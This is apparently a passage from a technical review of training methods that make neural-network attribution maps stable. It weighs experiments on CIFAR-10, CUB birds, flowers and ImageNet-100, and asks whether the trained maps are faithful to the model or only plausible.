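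Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, argued that map stability and prediction robustness are more completely separate. They added a term to adversarial training that either penalized or rewarded changes in the map under random noise. They then attacked each network's maps to make them resemble the maps of other images, and measured the squared distance that remained, with a larger distance counting as greater robustness. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with distances in units of 10⁻⁷.

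| Training | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 32.0 | 21.9 | 29.1% |
| With map changes penalized | 12.0 | 8.0 | 29.7% |
| With map changes rewarded | 70.2 | 36.3 | 29.3% |

Adversarial accuracy hardly changed across the three networks, while the distance left between map and target after the attack varied more than fourfold. The network rewarded for map changes had the most robust maps by this distance, but the easiest to manipulate relative to the starting distance. The attack closed 48% of the gap on that network and about a third on the other two. The remaining distance depends on the size of the attributions, so a network with large attributions starts far from any target. Rewarding map changes also reduced clean accuracy to 39%, from 67% with adversarial training alone.

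Some of their other results look unreliable. On Fashion-MNIST, one adversarially trained network classified 63% of clean images correctly and 74% of attacked ones, although a successful search for the worst perturbation cannot raise accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results show that the size of the maps can change greatly without affecting adversarial accuracy, as expected if only changes relative to the margin matter. However, all three networks were trained on perturbed images, so the experiment does not test whether a map penalty alone can protect predictions.

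## Do the trained maps explain the model better?

Even when a network's maps are stable and its predictions are robust, the maps can mislead people about how it works. Suppose a network recognizes gulls mainly from the sea behind them. A map that highlights the sea is faithful, meaning it reflects what the network uses, while a map that highlights the gull is plausible, meaning it matches what a person would expect. Either map could be stable. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) warn that maps that look reasonable to people may misrepresent the features behind a prediction.

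Chen and colleagues conceded in their paper on IG-NORM that "robust attribution does not necessarily mean that the attribution is correct". Stability still matters for faithfulness, because if a map changes sharply between two similar images while the network's response barely changes, the map cannot match both responses closely. Suppose removing a feature lowers the prediction by 0.5 for one image and by 0.4 for a nearly identical one, but the feature's score differs by 0.4 between them. The score's errors on the two images must then add up to at least 0.3. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proves a general bound of this kind.

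A stable map is not necessarily faithful to the model, since a constant map is perfectly stable. But *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports that adversarial retraining can improve both stability and faithfulness, so the effect of a particular loss has to be measured.

### Finding birds and flowers

Singh and colleagues tested whether ART's maps could locate objects. They used 5,794 photographs from CUB, a dataset of bird species, and trained the networks on species labels alone. They smoothed each map, fitted a box around its high scores, and compared the box with one drawn by hand around the bird. The fitted box counted as correct if the overlap was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together.

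The table gives the percentage of birds located correctly, first with input gradients and then with class activation maps. A class activation map is the sum of the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer, each weighted by how much it counts towards the class. ADL, a method designed for this task, hides the most distinctive parts of the object during training.

| Network | Training | Input gradient | Class activation map |
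|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 50.20 | 60.37 |
| | Adversarial | 66.73 | 55.24 |
| | ART | 82.65 | 58.87 |
| VGG | Ordinary | 72.54 | 48.75 |
| | ADL | 63.18 | 69.36 |
| | ART | 76.50 | 52.88 |

With input gradients, ART increased the share of birds located by 32 percentage points over ordinary training on ResNet-50, but by only 4 points on VGG. With class activation maps, the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 did slightly better than the one trained with ART.

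Singh and colleagues argue that ART's maps are better because they cover the whole object instead of only its most distinctive part. But they also mention that a network may recognize a bird by its beak. A faithful map of that network would highlight the beak, and the box drawn from it would be too small to count as correct. ART's higher score could therefore mean either that the network uses more of the bird, or that its gradient covers the whole bird while its decision still depends on the beak.

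The second possibility is a particular concern because ART trains the gradient to resemble the image. A bird that stands out from its background in the photograph will tend to stand out in the gradient too. In the extreme case, the shared function described by Srinivas and Fleuret could produce good boxes without changing any predictions.

ART does not train the class activation maps directly, so they provide a partial check. If the ResNet-50 had started to use more of the bird, these maps would probably have located birds better too, but their score fell by 1.5 points. The maps are coarse, so the drop is only weak evidence that the network did not change in this way. On VGG, both kinds of map improved by about 4 points, which is consistent with a real change in what the network uses. Adversarial training also raised the gradient score on ResNet-50 by 17 points without using the image as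 a target, so ART's gain may not come entirely from its target.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on 849 flower photographs with hand-drawn outlines. They turned each map into a mask of the flower and counted a success if the network named the flower correctly and the mask overlapped the true outline by at least half. With IG maps, the success rate was 34% for ordinary training, 42% for adversarial training and 60% for ART. With plain gradients, the rates were 24%, 25% and 32%.

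IG maps improved more than the gradient maps, even though ART trains the gradient. When the gradients look like the image, an IG map resembles the squared image, which could pick out a bright flower against dark leaves. A useful control would be to make a mask from the squared image without a network. If that mask did nearly as well as ART's, the test would show little about what the network uses.

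### What happens when pixels disappear?

Deletion and insertion test faithfulness more directly. Deletion removes the highest-scored pixels first and measures how fast the prediction falls. Insertion starts from a blank image, adds the highest-scored pixels first and measures how fast the prediction rises. Each test's score is the area under the resulting curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

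These scores depend on the network as well as the map. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared maps of the same photograph from an ordinary ResNet and an adversarially robust one. Neither map was good, but the robust network's map had the better deletion score and the ordinary network's had the better insertion score. This may be because a network that is less confident about incomplete images has a smaller area under both curves. A smaller area improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score, even if both networks' maps rank the pixels in the same order.

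Ordinary training also doesn't prepare a network for images with missing pixels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effect of interventions on the input and the model was trained for that kind of intervention. By this definition, deletion is a valid test only for a network trained on partly deleted images.

Nielsen and colleagues found the same conflict between the two tests. On an ordinary ResNet-18, IG ranked first of six attribution methods by deletion and last by insertion, and Grad-CAM's ranks were the reverse. They proposed a test that removes no pixels and instead repeatedly adds one tenth of the map to the image, on the theory that a more faithful map will make accuracy fall faster.

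They applied the test to an ordinary network, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. Across CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, neither kind of robust network had consistently more faithful maps than the ordinary network, although robust networks tend to have more plausible maps. The Bayesian network did best when the maps were plain gradients. The test is biased because it changes images along a gradient, as attacks do. It is likely to favour gradient maps, and a network that resists attacks may lose accuracy slowly even if its map is unfaithful. None of the three networks was trained with an attribution loss.

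### Flips instead of pixel noise

In July 2026, *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues) proposed an attribution loss that starts from a more faithful map. The loss uses visible geometric changes, mainly horizontal flips, instead of imperceptible pixel changes. The map should move with the image. If a network recognizes a dog by its head on the left, it should still rely on the head when a flip moves it to the right.

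Their map comes from LIMA, a search that tests how the network responds to different parts of the image. Training fine-tunes an already trained network.

1. Divide the image into 16 regions. Start from a black picture and add one region at a time, always choosing the one that most improves a score. The score is higher when the chosen regions alone support the predicted class, when the network is confident, and when the remaining regions give little support to that class.
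2. Stop once the chosen regions give the class a probability of 0.7. Use the result only if the network classified the full image correctly and confidently, and the chosen regions cover a small enough area.
3. Flip the image together with the ordered list of regions.
4. Update the weights so that the search would make the corresponding choices on the flipped image.

At each step of the search, let q(r*) be the score after adding the region that should come next, and q(r) the score after adding a rival. The loss is

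average of max(0, q(r) − q(r*) + δ) + max(0, 0.7 − p + δ)

where p is the probability of the class when the network sees only the final set of regions, and δ is a safety margin. The first term is zero when the right region beats every rival by at least δ. The second is zero when the final set passes the stopping threshold by the same margin.

Neither term contains an input gradient, so training needs no second derivatives. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, one pass through the data took 5.4 hours on one GPU, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Jiao and colleagues applied the loss only once every 20 updates to keep the time down.

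The experiments used two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. GC and CGC are earlier losses that make gradient-based maps consistent under such transformations.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| | GC | 91.9% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
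| | CGC | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| | LIMA-based loss | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| ViT-L/16 | Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| | GC | 89.8% | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| | CGC | 90.1% | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| | LIMA-based loss | 91.9% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The new loss gave the best stability, insertion and deletion scores on both networks and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. On the full ImageNet dataset, it lowered the accuracy of two convolutional networks by 0.1 and 0.3 points, but raised their accuracy on cropped, rotated, stretched and rescaled images by an average of 0.6 and 0.3 points.

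The stability gain may be smaller than it looks. The score compares the regions that LIMA selects before and after a flip. It divides their overlap by their combined area, and adds a penalty if that area exceeds two thirds of the image. Training on ViT-B/16 also shrank the average selection from 55% of the image to 31%. Two random selections covering 55% of an image would score about 0.08 after the penalty, while two covering 31% would score about 0.18 with no penalty. Smaller selections could therefore account for much of the rise from 0.14 to 0.27. (Other tables in the paper put the final area at 24% or 37%, for which the random score would be 0.14 or 0.23.)

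The insertion and deletion scores depend on the training too. Jiao and colleagues computed them with LIMA, which chooses regions using the same outputs that the scores measure. Training also teaches the network to recognize partly blacked-out images, which the ordinary network was not trained on.

If the network had only become better at recognizing incomplete images, its insertion score would have improved but its deletion score should have worsened. Both scores improved, so the network probably did come to depend on fewer regions. This change makes a short list of regions a more adequate explanation of the model, but it does not show that other kinds of map became more faithful.

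Jiao and colleagues partly addressed this with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based map for transformers, but they measured only how well it located objects. On ViT-B/16, the share of the Grad-ECLIP map inside the object's box rose from 74% to 75%, while LIMA's share rose from 55% to 68%. On ViT-L/16, the Grad-ECLIP result was better than with ordinary training but slightly worse than with CGC.

One of their variants shows the risk of relying on localization. It leaves out the part of the LIMA score that checks whether the remaining regions still support the class. The selected regions then touched the object's box in 92% of images, more than with any other version in that comparison. But these regions covered 81% of the image on average, so they were very likely to touch the box, and the insertion score fell to 0.21.

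The last check was a parameter-sensitivity test, which replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, a few layers at a time. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. The Grad-ECLIP maps did change, but Jiao and colleagues judged this by eye and gave no numbers. The test can detect an attribution method that traces edges whatever the weights, but not a network that has learned to produce image-like gradients, because randomizing the weights would destroy those gradients too.

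### Have the other losses passed such tests?

There appear to be no published insertion or deletion scores for IG-NORM, AAT or ART. Joo and colleagues did run an insertion test on networks trained with their cosine loss, and found maps that were stable but uninformative.

R2ET has had the most varied tests. Chen, Guo and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the number of features they had to remove to flip a prediction on six datasets. Comprehensiveness is the change in the prediction after removing the top features, and should be large. Sufficiency is the change after removing all the other features, and should be small. The full version of R2ET beat ordinary training on comprehensiveness on all six datasets. On sufficiency, it did better on only one dataset and tied on two. It needed fewer removals than ordinary training to flip the prediction on three of the six.

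These measures also depend on how strongly a network reacts to missing features. On the Adult dataset, adversarial training had a much worse comprehensiveness score than ordinary training (0.14 against 0.43) but a better sufficiency score (0.08 against 0.18). A network would produce this pattern if its output hardly changed no matter which features were removed. Removing random features from each network's input would help separate the quality of the ranking from the network's general sensitivity. Even if the ranking is faithful, R2ET may have artificially widened the gaps between feature scores.

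*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) combines input-gradient regularization with a penalty on changes in predictions under small perturbations. It reports more faithful explanations, but training takes 2.1 times as long. The method also trains the classifier on its own ranking of important words, so the robustness terms may not account for all of the improvement.

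*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2024) trains models to improve two faithfulness scores, insertion and deletion, while maintaining the models' accuracy. For a model trained this way, a good insertion score is therefore not independent evidence of faithfulness.

A more independent test would plant a cue whose role is known in advance. For example, researchers could add a faint mark to every training photograph of one class, then move the mark to other photographs to confirm that the network relies on it. A faithful map would have to highlight the mark. Chen and colleagues suggested that their training might discourage networks from using such spurious cues, but left this to future research. The same experiment could test their suggestion and show whether ART's maps highlight the mark or just the brightest parts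 of the picture.
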